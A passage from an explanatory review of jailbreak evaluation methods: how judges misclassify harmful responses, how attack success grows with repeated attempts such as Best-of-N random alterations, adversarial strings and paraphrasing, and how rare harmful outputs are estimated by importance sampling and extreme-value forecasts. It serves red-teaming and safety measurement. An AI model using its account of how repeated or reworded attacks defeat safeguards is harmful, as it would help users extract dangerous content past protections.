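The proposed remedy first uses this comparison to find the categories where the failure rate depends on the judge. Another language model, GPT-5.2, then relabels the responses in those categories without access to the earlier verdicts. Garak's judges agreed with this verifier 72% of the time and Grok 89%, although Garak's judges agreed with it more often in four categories. Operators can therefore replace a Garak judge with Grok only where the gain is worth the cost. Replacing the first few judges raised agreement to about 82% for an extra 15 cents per scan. Replacing all 22 cost $5.25 and gave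 slightly lower agreement than replacing only 17.

Even with Grok as the judge, the researchers estimate that reported rates could be too high or too low by up to 33 percentage points. They calculated this maximum from how often Grok and the verifier disagreed in each category. The rates are off by less where errors in opposite directions partly cancel.

How much the remedy improves accuracy depends on the verifier, which is also a language model. One of the researchers labelled 200 responses by hand and agreed with the verifier on 93% of them. This is encouraging, but the sample averages only eight responses per category. Grok and GPT-5.2 may also share mistakes that keyword rules do not make. If so, part of the apparent gain is only agreement between similar models.

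### Judges under attack

The researchers behind *A Coin Flip for Safety* tested whether judges remain reliable on responses to attacks. They took 100 requests from HarmBench and sent them to four models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, using plain requests and four automated attacks. A StrongREJECT classifier screened the responses, and people labelled 6,642 of those it had flagged. According to the paper's counts, the human graders considered only 1,437 of these, or 22%, to be harmful. (The text prints the percentages the other way round, but it also describes the lowest harm ratings as the most common.)

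Four other judges then classified a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so guessing would be right half the time. Many of their scores were close to that. The HarmBench classifier, which had done well in Souly's comparison, scored 45% on Llama-3.1-8B's responses to plain requests and 58% on those of a larger Gemma model. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because Souly's sample contained many easy-to-judge responses, whereas this one contained only responses that one judge had already flagged. The coin flip in the title therefore describes difficult cases. Accuracy across a whole test would be much higher, because most responses are plain refusals.

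Attack success rates are based on the responses a judge flags as harmful. Best-of-N, an attack that tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of each request, gives the judge many chances to make a mistake. In one comparison, it had the highest reported success rate of all the attacks, but the lowest after the researchers multiplied each rate by the share of flagged responses that were actually harmful. Some attacks also use a judge's score to guide their search, which can lead them towards responses that the judge wrongly flags. Human ratings of harm did not clearly increase as these attacks progressed.

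The team recommends collecting several flagged responses for each goal instead of stopping at the first. If only 22% of flagged responses are really harmful and the errors are independent, one flagged response gives a 22% chance that the goal was achieved, while five give about 71%. Adding more judges helps less, because on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with the human graders. Restricting the test to the 41 requests that were easiest to judge raised average accuracy to 70% but also changed which goals the success rate describes.

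Judges can also miss real harm. *A Coin Flip for Safety* cites a 2025 study by Li and colleagues in which some attacks on the judge made it classify every harmful output as safe. It also cites Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant, who found that year that opening a response with an apology could shift judges' preferences by up to 98%. A test that only corrects false alarms would leave these errors in place.

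### Choosing a cut-off

Converting graded scores into an attack success rate requires a cut-off. The fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge gives scores of 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, and Angell and colleagues counted 0.75 or more as harmful. Souly and colleagues reported average scores instead. Suppose one jailbreak gets answers scoring 1 to half of the requests and refusals to the rest, while another gets answers scoring 0.5 to every request. Both average 0.5, but their success rates are 50% and 0% with a cut-off of 0.75, and 50% and 100% with a cut-off of 0.5. Publishing the full distribution of scores lets readers distinguish between the two kinds of attack.

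The cut-off for harm can also depend on what the model would produce without its safeguards. In red teaming for Anthropic's classifiers, Cunningham and colleagues had language models write a list of criteria for each question and check how many each answer met. An answer counted as harmful if it met at least half as many criteria as an answer from a model without safeguards.

This rule measures how much of the model's knowledge the safeguards withheld, which is useful for judging the safeguards. It is less suited to measuring danger, because the cut-off rises with the model's ability. If a newer model met 30 of the criteria without safeguards, the cut-off would be 15. An answer that met 12 would then no longer count as harmful, although it would be just as useful to an attacker.

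Any cut-off for single answers can also miss partial successes that add up. Suppose an attacker gets three answers to the same question, which meet 7, 7 and 6 of the 20 criteria with no overlap. Each falls below the cut-off of 10, so the recorded success rate is zero, but together the answers cover everything the unprotected model would have given. If all three answers met the same 7 criteria, the recorded rate would still be zero, but the attacker would have gained much less. Testers can distinguish these cases by keeping the result for each criterion and counting the criteria that at least one answer met. This count is an upper limit on the attacker's gain, because the pieces may contradict each other and a non-expert may not know which ones are correct.

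## How the success rate grows with repeated attempts

For a single prompt with elicitation probability *p*, the formula for ASR@k reduces to the chance of at least one harmful response in *k* independent tries:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each try independently has a probability *p* of success and *p* is 1%, the chance of at least one success is 10% after 10 tries, 63% after 100 and over 99.9% after 1,000. If *p* is 0.01%, the chance is 1% after 100 tries, 10% after 1,000 and 63% after 10,000. For small *p*, an attacker who makes 1/*p* tries has about a 63% chance of success, and one who makes three times as many has about a 95% chance. If a safeguard makes harmful responses a hundred times rarer, the attacker therefore needs about a hundred times as many tries for the same chance of success. That may stop a person typing by hand, but not necessarily a program that sends requests automatically.

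If each try has the same independent chance *p* of producing harmful text, the chance that all *k* tries fail is (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which shrinks by the same factor with each extra try. When *p* is 1%, it halves every 69 tries. A prompt is therefore unlikely to keep failing for many times 1/*p* tries. Across a list of harmful requests, the share for which every try has failed falls much more slowly than this formula predicts.

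### A slower curve for a whole list

Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how the success rate grows with repeated attempts on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench. Their attack sends randomly altered versions of a request until one works or it reaches the attempt limit. They read the responses that their automated judge had flagged and discarded those it had flagged by mistake. Their standard for success was low, since they counted any answer that gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

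Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful answers to 0.6% of the requests when the researchers sent each one once without altering it. When they repeatedly sent altered versions, it gave harmful answers to 41% of the requests within 100 tries and 78% within 10,000. GPT-4o reached 89%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had answered none of the plain requests, reached 50% with its optional safety filter switched off. At 500 tries, altered versions succeeded on between 3.5 and 22 times as many requests as plain repetition did, depending on the model. These models date from 2024 and newer ones have replaced them, so the percentages don't describe current models.

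The growth followed a pattern that held across several models and also for attacks through images and sound:

−log(ASR@k) ≈ a × k⁻ᵇ

When the success rate is high, the left side is close to the share of goals that the attacker has not yet achieved. At an ASR of 90%, for example, it is 0.105. The right side is a power law, so every tenfold increase in *k* multiplies it by the same factor. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) lists fitted values for Claude 3.5 Sonnet of *a* = 3.436 and *b* = 0.312, which means that ten times as many tries reduce the left side by about half. The fitted curve gives success rates of 44% at 100 tries and 82% at 10,000, a few points above the measured ones.

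This is far slower than the exponential fall for a single prompt, where ten times as many tries can take the chance of failure from 37% to almost nothing. But when Schaeffer and colleagues plotted each of the 159 requests separately, every one followed the exponential curve. They found the same contrast in data from a family of small models repeatedly attempting mathematics problems, so the cause is not specific to jailbreaks.

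### Why hard goals slow the average

This happens because goals differ in difficulty. Users achieve the easy ones in the first few tries, and the average then depends more and more on the hard ones that remain.

A hypothetical set of goals shows how this produces a power law. Suppose that one try has a 10% chance of success for half of the goals, 1% for a quarter, 0.1% for an eighth, and so on. After 10 tries at each goal, 65% of the goals remain unachieved, falling to 33% after 100 tries, 16% after 1,000 and 8% after 10,000. Each tenfold increase in tries nearly completes one group, and the harder groups that are left contain half as many goals as before. The chance that any one goal remains unachieved falls exponentially, but the share of all goals that remain halves with each tenfold increase, which is a power law with an exponent of 0.30. That is close to the fitted value for Claude 3.5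 Sonnet.

Schaeffer and colleagues prove a general version. Let f(p) be the density of single-attempt success probabilities across the goals, which is high where many goals have similar values of *p*. The average follows a power law with exponent *b* if, close to zero, the density has the form:

f(p) ≈ C × pᵇ⁻¹

For large *k*, −log(ASR@k) is then approximately C × Γ(b) × k⁻ᵇ, where *C* is a constant and Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers between the integers. Under mild conditions, a power law in the average also implies a density of this form. With such a density, the share of goals whose success probability is below a small value ε is proportional to εᵇ. When *b* is 0.30, making ε ten times smaller halves the number of goals below it, as in the invented list.

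Only goals with a single-try success rate near zero affect the exponent. Two models with the same average single-try success rate could therefore have very different exponents if one has many such goals and the other has hardly any.

The attack's success rate on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law allows, and the attack succeeded on every request within the budget. For this model, the list had no tail of extremely hard requests to slow the average, so the average reflected the exponential behaviour of the individual requests.

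The exponent therefore depends on the list of requests as well as the model. If a developer removed the hardest requests from a test, the success rate would grow faster even though the model hadn't changed. Schaeffer and colleagues suggest that power laws may be common partly because benchmark writers aim for a spread of difficulty, and partly because researchers are more likely to pay attention to results that show a neat pattern.

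### A formula for goals of mixed difficulty

Feng and colleagues assume that the success probabilities follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the range from 0 to 1. They call the resulting method SABER, for scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk. The Beta density has two shape parameters, α and β. (This α is unrelated to the true failure rate that Chouldechova and colleagues denote by the same letter.)

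f(p) = pᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵝ⁻¹ / B(α, β)

The constant B(α, β) makes the total probability equal 1. A goal with success probability *p* survives *k* tries with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the expected share of goals that survive is the average of this quantity over the distribution:

∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp = ∫ pᵅ⁻¹ × (1 − p)ᵝ⁺ᵏ⁻¹ dp / B(α, β)

Multiplying by (1 − p)ᵏ has only raised the second exponent by *k*. The integral on the right is therefore B(α, β + k), and the surviving share is:

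B(α, β + k) / B(α, β) = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + k) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + k)]

For large *k*, the ratio Γ(β + k) / Γ(α + β + k) is close to k⁻ᵅ. This gives the scaling law:

ASR@k ≈ 1 − c × k⁻ᵅ, where c = Γ(α + β) / Γ(β)

When p is close to zero, the Beta density is proportional to pᵅ⁻¹. This is the condition that Schaeffer's team found, with α in place of *b*. A larger α means the success rate grows faster, although one sentence in the SABER paper has this reversed.

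Feng and colleagues used α = 0.4 and β = 4 in a simulation. With these values, the average success probability, α / (α + β), is about 9%, but the probability varies widely between goals. It is below 1 in 1,000 for about 12% of goals and below 1 in 10,000 for about 5%. The table compares this list of goals with one on which every goal has the same 9% chance.

| Tries per goal | Goals of mixed difficulty | Goals that all have a 9% chance |
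|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% |
| 1,000 | 89% | nearly 100% |
| 10,000 | 96% | nearly 100% |

An attacker needs about 33 tries per goal to reach a 96% success rate on the equal list, but about 10,000 on the mixed list. Someone who put the 9% into the formula for a single prompt would greatly overestimate the success rate after 100 tries on the mixed list and miss how much an attacker can still gain from further tries.

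### Forecasting 1,000 tries from 100

Testers can use such a law to predict the success rate for more attempts than they can run. The simplest method is to treat each goal's observed success rate as its true probability of success per try, so 2 successes in 100 tries become a probability of 2%, and then apply the formula for repeated attempts. This goes wrong for goals that never succeeded in the test, because it gives them a probability of zero and predicts that they will never succeed. Some of them will really have a probability of 1 in 500, and most of those would succeed at least once within 1,000 tries.

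SABER uses the counts for all the goals to estimate the shape of the distribution, including the part near zero that 100 tries cannot measure goal by goal. It then starts from the measured rate at the smaller budget *n* and extends it to the larger budget *N*:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n / N)ᵅ

In the example with α = 0.4, a success rate of 74% after 100 tries leaves 26% of goals unmet. Ten times as many tries should cut that share to about 40% of its value, or roughly 10%. The forecast success rate for 1,000 tries is therefore about 90%, close to the 89% in the table.

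Feng and colleagues tested SABER with three attacks, two models and two judges, on 159 HarmBench requests. Across the twelve combinations, SABER's forecasts from 100 tries missed the measured rate at 1,000 tries by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the simple forecast. (The paper's introduction gives 1.25 for SABER, but the abstract gives 1.66, which matches the average of the errors in the results table.) For random text alterations against GPT-4.1-mini, with HarmBench's own classifier as the judge, the measured rate was 92.6%, compared with forecasts of 89.4% from SABER and 77.2% from the simple method.

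The average error makes both methods look somewhat more accurate than they are, because in several combinations the success rate was already close to 100%, which left little room for error. SABER's largest error was 6 percentage points. It was less precise at predicting how many tries an attacker would need to reach a 95% success rate. Using data from 200 tries per goal, it predicted 466, 382 and 197 tries for three combinations, while the true numbers were 484, 320 and 223.

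Testers do not seem to need a very long list of requests. The average forecast error rose from 1.7 points with 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. These forecasts apply only to the kinds of request on the list and to the attack and judge that produced the data, so a tester who uses another attack has to measure the distribution again.

Hughes and colleagues had earlier fitted a power law to 1,000 tries and used it to forecast the success rate at the full budgets of 7,200 or 10,000, with an average error of 4.6 percentage points. The forecasts were consistently too low for models with high final success rates. False alarms from the judge also ended some runs early, which produced a misleading plateau in the curves for Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.

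### Models that change places as the budget grows

The success rate can grow with repeated attempts even without random alterations. In the 10,000-sample experiment by Angell and colleagues, attempts at the same request differed only because of chance in the model's output. The table shows, for each model, the share of the 313 requests that produced at least one harmful response.

| Model | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
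|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The first column only approximates ASR@1 because it used a different method from the 10,000 samples, which were drawn randomly at a temperature of 1.0. A single random draw might have given slightly different starting figures, and part of each increase comes from the change of method. That part is probably small for Llama-3.1-8B, since one random draw per request is unlikely to explain much of the rise from 1.6% to 74.0%.

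On the usual test, which takes one greedy response per request, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe, with about five harmful answers each. With a modest number of samples, Llama gave harmful responses to fewer requests than Qwen. The order reversed after about 1,000 samples per request, and by 10,000 Llama's rate was 10 percentage points higher. The usual test is also a poor guide to Phi-4, which scored close to Llama and Qwen on one response but had less than half the rate of either after 10,000 samples.

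Such reversals occur because difficulty is spread differently across requests. One model may fail often on a few requests and almost never on many others, while another fails often on fewer requests but once in a few thousand tries on a large number. The first model looks worse in a short test and better in a long one. Rankings of attacks can reverse for the same reason. In Feng and colleagues' results on GPT-4.1-mini, random text alterations overtook a rival attack by the fifteenth try, and at 1,000 tries their success rate was 92.6%, against 75.2% for the rival. A buyer who expects persistent attackers should therefore not rely on a ranking from single responses.

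### Whether it really is a power law

Two papers from 2026 disagree about how the curve continues when the number of attempts is large. This matters for forecasting because several curves can fit the first 100 attempts about equally well and then diverge.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that the exponent increases slowly with the number of tries. In his model, each goal's success probability *p* has a log-normal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. This distribution has fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution does, because its density near zero falls off faster than any power of *p*. As a result, each tenfold increase in tries removes a larger share of the remaining failures than the one before. With the values fitted to the small model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, his formula gives an exponent of about 0.5 at 100 tries and about 1.5 at 10,000.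 Multiplying the tries by ten would leave roughly a third of the failures near 100 tries and about 3% near 10,000.

To test the model, Biroli attacked five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most attacks added random noise to a language model's internal representation of the request, and he set the noise strength so that typically 1 to 5% of responses were harmful. His percentages therefore don't measure how safe these models are in ordinary use, and the attack requires a copy of the weights. The results are still evidence about the shape of the curve, because fits to the first 100 noisy versions of each request predicted the outcome at 10,000 with each of two different judges. A smaller test with altered text, closer to the attack used by Hughes's team, supported the same structure.

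The earlier data give his argument some support. Hughes and colleagues noticed that the curve for GPT-4o bent slightly toward faster success than a power law predicts. In the SABER results, nine of the twelve forecasts were too low, two were too high and one was exact. A rising exponent would make forecasts too low, although most of the shortfalls were only a point or two and could have other causes. It is safer for a developer to assume that a power law fitted to a small test may understate what an attacker with a much larger budget could achieve.

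The other account comes from Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, who describe a crossover between slow and fast growth. They start from the probability that a response is safe, which varies from request to request, and ask how high it gets for the safest requests of all. If that maximum is e^(−μ), the share of goals that survive *k* tries is approximately:

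1 − ASR@k ≈ C × e^(−μk) × k^(−ν)

The constant ν depends on how many requests lie near the maximum. If some requests come arbitrarily close to perfect safety, μ is zero and the exponential factor disappears, leaving a power law. If even the safest requests have some chance of producing a harmful response, μ is positive and the exponential factor eventually dominates.

In experiments by Halder and colleagues, a strong attack could move a model from one kind of growth to the other. Without an attack, Llama-3.2-3B had a probability close to 1 of responding safely to most requests. Adding a string of characters designed to break refusals lowered the maximum probability to about 0.9. Every request then had at least about a 10% chance of producing harmful text on each try, so the chance of 50 safe responses in a row was at most about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5%. Larger open models such as OLMo-2-32B showed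 a similar change. For a stronger commercial model from OpenAI, the growth under attack still looked like a power law. The researchers did not study how additional defences, such as filters, would affect these curves.

Biroli replies that the crossover may result from short lists of requests. Any list of a few hundred requests contains a hardest one. Once the number of tries far exceeds what that request needs, the share of requests that have never succeeded falls exponentially, even if harder requests outside the list would have continued the power law. This is a good reason not to extend an exponential curve from a benchmark to every possible request. It does not explain the whole result, because Halder's team used the same requests with and without the attack string, and the fast growth came with the string. The attack seems to have raised the chance of success for even the most resistant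 requests on the list.

In all of these formulas, the success rate approaches 100% as *k* grows, which rules out goals that can never succeed. But some goals may be impossible because the model lacks the necessary knowledge or a filter blocks every useful answer on the subject. If 5% of the goals were impossible, the curve would level off at 95%. A hundred tries per goal are too few to distinguish impossible goals from those that succeed once in a million tries, so the prediction that every goal eventually succeeds comes from the assumed distribution, not the data.

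### What counts as another try

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each try is a fresh draw. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that this requires randomness in either how the attacker writes the prompt or how the system responds. If neither varies, every try is the same. Hughes and colleagues gained very little from 500 tries when they repeated unaltered requests at temperature zero. *Depth, Not Breadth* recommends checking for this problem by dividing the number of distinct responses to each goal by the number of tries. The ratio was typically between 0.97 and 1.00 in the paper's main experiments, so nearly every try produced a new response.

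A high score on this check is necessary but not sufficient, because attempts can produce differently worded responses and still tend to succeed or fail together. When Hughes and colleagues sent altered prompts that had worked once again, they got another harmful response only about 20% of the time. That rate is still far higher than for a typical new alteration, so some alterations work much better than others for a particular request.

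Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of alterations to a prompt have a 20% chance of success and the rest have none, so the average chance per try is 1%. An attacker who sends 100 different alterations once each has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, as the formula predicts. The chance falls to 37% for an attacker who sends 10 alterations 10 times each, and to 5% for one who sends a single alteration 100 times. All three attackers make 100 tries and could receive 100 distinct responses, so a report of ASR@100 should state how many different prompts were sent and how many responses were sampled for each.

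The attempts in the published data also depart from independence in a smaller way. Hughes's team sent them in batches of 60 and stopped working on a request once an attempt had succeeded. Schaeffer and colleagues, who used these data, acknowledge that it was not fully correct to call them "independent attempts". They expect this to have a minor effect on their results and note that it does not affect the proofs.

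The formula also assumes that the attacker's method stays fixed, so *p* stays the same for each goal. Attackers who learn from refusals can raise *p*, and even rewording a request without hostile intent can change it greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 ordinary paraphrases of each request, then estimated the chance of harm for every version indirectly, without mass sampling. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million for the original wording and 28% for the worst paraphrase. An even chance of success would take more than 5 million tries with the original wording, but only two or three with that paraphrase. Curves based on repeating the same wording can therefore greatly understate what an attacker achieves by rephrasing.

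Attackers may also get far fewer tries than the researchers, who could make thousands because nobody stopped them. A commercial provider may ban an account after a series of suspicious requests. On the mixed list in the Beta example, an attacker limited to 10 tries per goal would achieve 41% of the goals, compared with 96% for 10,000 tries.

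## Estimating harmful outputs too rare to appear in ordinary tests

A safety test usually contains hundreds or thousands of queries, while people send language models billions a day. A failure too rare to appear in the test can therefore happen every day once the model is in use. A provider can ban a single attacker who makes ten thousand suspicious requests, but it can't ban ten thousand customers who make one request each.

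Angell and colleagues give the example of a model that receives a million queries a day and responds harmfully to one in a million. It produces an average of one harmful output a day, but the chance of at least one on a given day is only about 63%, the same as for an attacker who makes 1/*p* tries. About 37% of days have no harmful outputs, but about 26% have two or more, so the average is still one. In a footnote, they treat the expected number and the chance as equal, which is a good approximation only when both are small. Over a week, the chance of at least one harmful output is 99.9%. At a billion queries a day, the same model would produce about 1,000 harmful outputs daily, but a test of 1,000 queries would have only a 0.1% chance of finding one.

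The rate in this example is per query, averaged over everything that users send. Most queries are harmless, so this rate will normally be much lower than an attack success rate.

### What a clean test proves

Suppose testers draw *n* queries at random from the traffic they expect, sample one response to each, and find nothing harmful. If the true rate of harmful output is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which a clean result would have only a 5% chance:

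(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × log(1 − p) = log 0.05 ≈ −3

For small *p*, log(1 − p) is very close to −p, which gives:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 clean trials, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3%. At a million queries a day, that would be 3,000 harmful outputs. To show with the same confidence that the average is no more than one a day, testers would need about 3 million clean trials.

When a test of n trials finds no failures, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 trials. The true rate may be far lower. A model that fails once in 100,000 queries will usually pass a test of 1,000 trials and get the same bound as a model that never fails. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/n. If the judge catches only 80% of harmful outputs, 1,000 trials are equivalent to 800, and the bound when no failures are found rises to 0.375%.

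Testers can also overstate *n*. If they draw 100 responses to each of ten prompts, they have 1,000 responses but only ten independent prompts. When all the responses are harmless, the 0.3% applies to the average over those ten prompts. For the wider population, the test only shows that the share of prompts with a substantial chance of producing harm is probably below about 26%. (With so few trials, the approximation 3/n is slightly too high, so this figure comes from the exact formula.)

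### Queries from outside the test

The derivation assumes that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. An attacker breaks this assumption by deliberately choosing unusual queries. Suppose one in ten million ordinary queries contains a wording that defeats the safeguards every time. This wording adds 0.00001% to the average failure rate, and a test of 1,000 ordinary queries would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who knows the wording can use it in every query and succeed every time.

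Even ordinary rewording can take a request outside what a test covered. Angell and colleagues drew 100 responses to each of 100 harmful requests, and Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful response to 11% of the requests. When they replaced each request with whichever of its 25 ordinary paraphrases had the highest estimated risk, that share rose to 61%. It rose from 5% to 31% for Phi-4 and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. For requests that drew no harmful responses at first, the tests gave valid bounds for the original wording, but those bounds would have been badly misleading if applied to the same requests in other words.

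When estimating failure rates among ordinary users, developers can at least make the test resemble real use. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which the new model writes the next response to the beginnings of past conversations. In six of nine categories of disallowed content, this predicted the rate after release better than a test made of deliberately challenging prompts. Differences between the test environment and the live service, such as the tools available to the model, affected the estimates more than changes in the conversations did. The method does not enlarge the sample, however, and Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that such simulations measure rates less precisely when the event is rare enough.

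### Importance sampling

If a prompt has an elicitation probability of 1 in 10,000, testers need about a million samples to see roughly 100 harmful responses, enough to measure the probability to within about 10%. Importance sampling, a long-established technique for rare events, reduces the number of samples needed by drawing from a different distribution and correcting for the difference. Angell and colleagues applied it to harmful text.

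They begin with a second version of the model that is more prone to harmful output, which they call the proposal model. For a given prompt *c*, they sample *k* answers from the proposal model instead of the real one. A judge marks each answer as harmful or harmless. They then calculate how probable each answer was under the real model, p(x | c), and under the proposal model, q(x | c). The ratio of the two is the answer's weight. If the proposal model was 500 times as likely as the real model to write a certain harmful answer, that answer counts as 1/500 of a harmful answer. The estimate of the elicitation probability is the average:

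estimate = (w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₖhₖ) / k, where wᵢ = p(xᵢ | c) / q(xᵢ | c)

Here hᵢ is 1 if the judge marks answer *i* as harmful and 0 if not.

A small invented example shows the correction at work. Suppose there are only two possible harmful answers to a prompt, A and B:

| Answer | Chance under the real model | Chance under the proposal model | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0009 | 0.3 | 0.003 |
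| B | 0.0001 | 0.2 | 0.0005 |
| Anything harmless | 0.999 | 0.5 | not needed |

The true probability of harm is 0.0009 + 0.0001, or 0.1%. Ten samples from the real model would have a 99% chance of containing nothing harmful. Ten samples from the proposal model might contain A three times, B twice and harmless answers five times. The estimate is then:

(3 × 0.003 + 2 × 0.0005) / 10 = 0.001

This sample happens to match the expected proportions, so the estimate is exact. A sample with four A's and one B would give 0.00125, which is still close.

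The method works because the proposal model writes answer *x* with probability q(x | c), and each appearance has weight p(x | c) / q(x | c). The product is p(x | c), so on average every harmful answer contributes its probability under the real model.

The estimate is unbiased only if the proposal model has some chance of writing every harmful answer that the real model could write. Nobody has a list of those answers in advance, so in practice the proposal model needs some chance of writing any answer the real model could. If the proposal model in the example could never write B, the estimate would average 0.0009 instead of 0.001, and drawing more samples would not reveal the gap.

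An unbiased estimate can still be very noisy. An answer's weight is the product of one ratio for each token, so small differences between the models multiply. If the two probabilities differ by 5% at every one of 200 tokens, always in the same direction, the weight differs from 1 by a factor of about 17,000. A few answers with enormous weights can then dominate the estimate. The ideal proposal model would write only harmful answers, in the same proportions as the real model does. Every weight would then equal the true probability of a harmful answer, and a single sample would be enough. Building this model would require already knowing the harmful answers and their probabilities, so the researchers compared a range of candidates and picked the one closest to the ideal. The most harmful candidate was not necessarily the best, because it could differ too much from the real model.

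### How well it worked

Angell and colleagues tested the method on the same five small models and 313 harmful requests as in their 10,000-sample experiment, so they could compare its estimates with directly measured rates. Importance sampling matched those rates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities near 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would contain no harmful output about 95% of the time.

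They also estimated how often two models flattered the user or made up facts in reply to innocent questions. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer behaviour.

The evidence is weaker for the smallest probabilities. The researchers left out requests that produced nothing harmful in 10,000 direct samples, because there was no measured rate to compare with. Yet the paper lists estimates as low as 5 in a trillion for one request to Phi-4. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 clean samples only show that a rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, so they can't confirm or contradict such a figure. These estimates depend entirely on how well the proposal model covers the harmful answers, and it is safest to read them as "very rare under this wording".

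Importance sampling does not remove the judge's false alarms either, and it can make their effect more variable. A plain refusal is typically more likely under the real model than under the proposal model, so its weight can be above 1. If the weight is 3, one wrongly flagged refusal among 500 samples adds 0.6 percentage points to the estimate, 60 times a true rate of 1 in 10,000.

The method also requires access to the model's internals to make the proposal model and to calculate the probability of text that the real model did not write. A developer has this access to its own models, but an outside tester who can only send prompts and read replies does not. The experiments covered only single messages to models that do not reason at length before answering. The researchers explain how to extend the calculation to conversations and reasoning models but did not test this.

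*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that samples only from the original model, so it doesn't need a second version of the model. The method periodically shifts sampling towards unfinished answers that look more likely to end in the rare event. The paper reports more efficient and reliable estimates than direct sampling on safety-related tasks, with both small and large models.

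### Three ways to measure risk across many queries

Before releasing a model, a developer needs to know how it will respond to a huge number of prompts, most of them not yet written. Jones and colleagues forecast the risk from these prompts using a much smaller test. They start from each query's elicitation probability, p(x), because it is informative even when every sampled response is harmless.

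They define three measures of risk for *n* queries. The worst-query risk is the highest elicitation probability among them:

max p(xᵢ)

The behaviour frequency is the share of queries whose elicitation probability is above some threshold τ, such as 50%. It counts only queries that produce the behaviour fairly reliably:

P(p(x) > τ), for a query x drawn from the distribution

The aggregate risk is the chance of at least one harmful output when the model answers each query once:

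1 − (1 − p(x₁)) × (1 − p(x₂)) × … × (1 − p(xₙ))

In a hypothetical set of 10,000 queries, 9,999 each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response and one has a 40% chance. The worst-query risk is 40%, the behaviour frequency is 1 in 10,000 with a threshold of 30%, and the aggregate risk is about 46%. If a developer fixes the one bad query, the worst-query risk falls to 1 in 100,000 and the behaviour frequency to zero, but the aggregate risk is still nearly 10%. The researchers also found in their data that the aggregate risk could be high even when no single query was likely to produce the behaviour.

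Someone worried about a prompt that attackers could share and reuse would look at the worst query, while someone worried about any single leak of dangerous information would look at the aggregate risk.

### Extending a straight line

All three measures depend heavily on the few most dangerous queries. A deployment of 100,000 queries will probably include some that are more dangerous than any in a test of 1,000. Jones and colleagues predict how dangerous those queries will be by studying how quickly risk rises among the highest-risk queries in the test.

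They first convert each elicitation probability into a score:

ψ = −log(−log p)

The score rises with *p* but spreads out the tiny probabilities. With natural logarithms, a probability of 1 in a million has a score of −2.63, 1 in 10,000 has −2.22, and 50% has +0.37. The researchers then assume that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of queries scoring above ψ falls along a straight line:

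log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

The slope *a* is negative. Setting the share to 1/n gives the score that only one query in *n* exceeds:

ψ(n) ≈ −(log n + b) / a

Each tenfold increase in the number of queries therefore adds the same amount to the top score. The researchers find *a* and *b* by fitting the line to the ten highest scores in the test. They then extend the line to the number of queries in the deployment and convert the result back into a probability.

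Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the fitted line puts the one-in-100 query at a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the one-in-1,000 query at 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 1.5. Equal steps in the score shrink the exponent by equal factors, so it will be about 2.7 for the one-in-10,000 query and 1.8 for the one-in-100,000 query, or probabilities of about 0.2% and 1.7%. A developer who sampled each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have seen nothing harmful, but could expect a deployment of 100,000 queries to include one that produces harmful text about once in 60 tries.

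Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, gives the straight line some support. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random values follows one of three families of distributions, and the line is correct for one of them, the Gumbel family. The researchers assume that elicitation scores belong to this family, by analogy with the regular way language models improve during training. They acknowledge that a small test may not reach far enough into the extremes for the line to hold, and that a fit to ten points is sensitive to which queries were in the test.

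### How accurate the forecasts were

For their main experiments on misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 dangerous chemical and biological subjects and had a model without refusal training generate as many as 100,000 queries about each. They used small test sets drawn from these queries to forecast the risk in much larger sets. The models they tested included Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Haiku, both from 2024.

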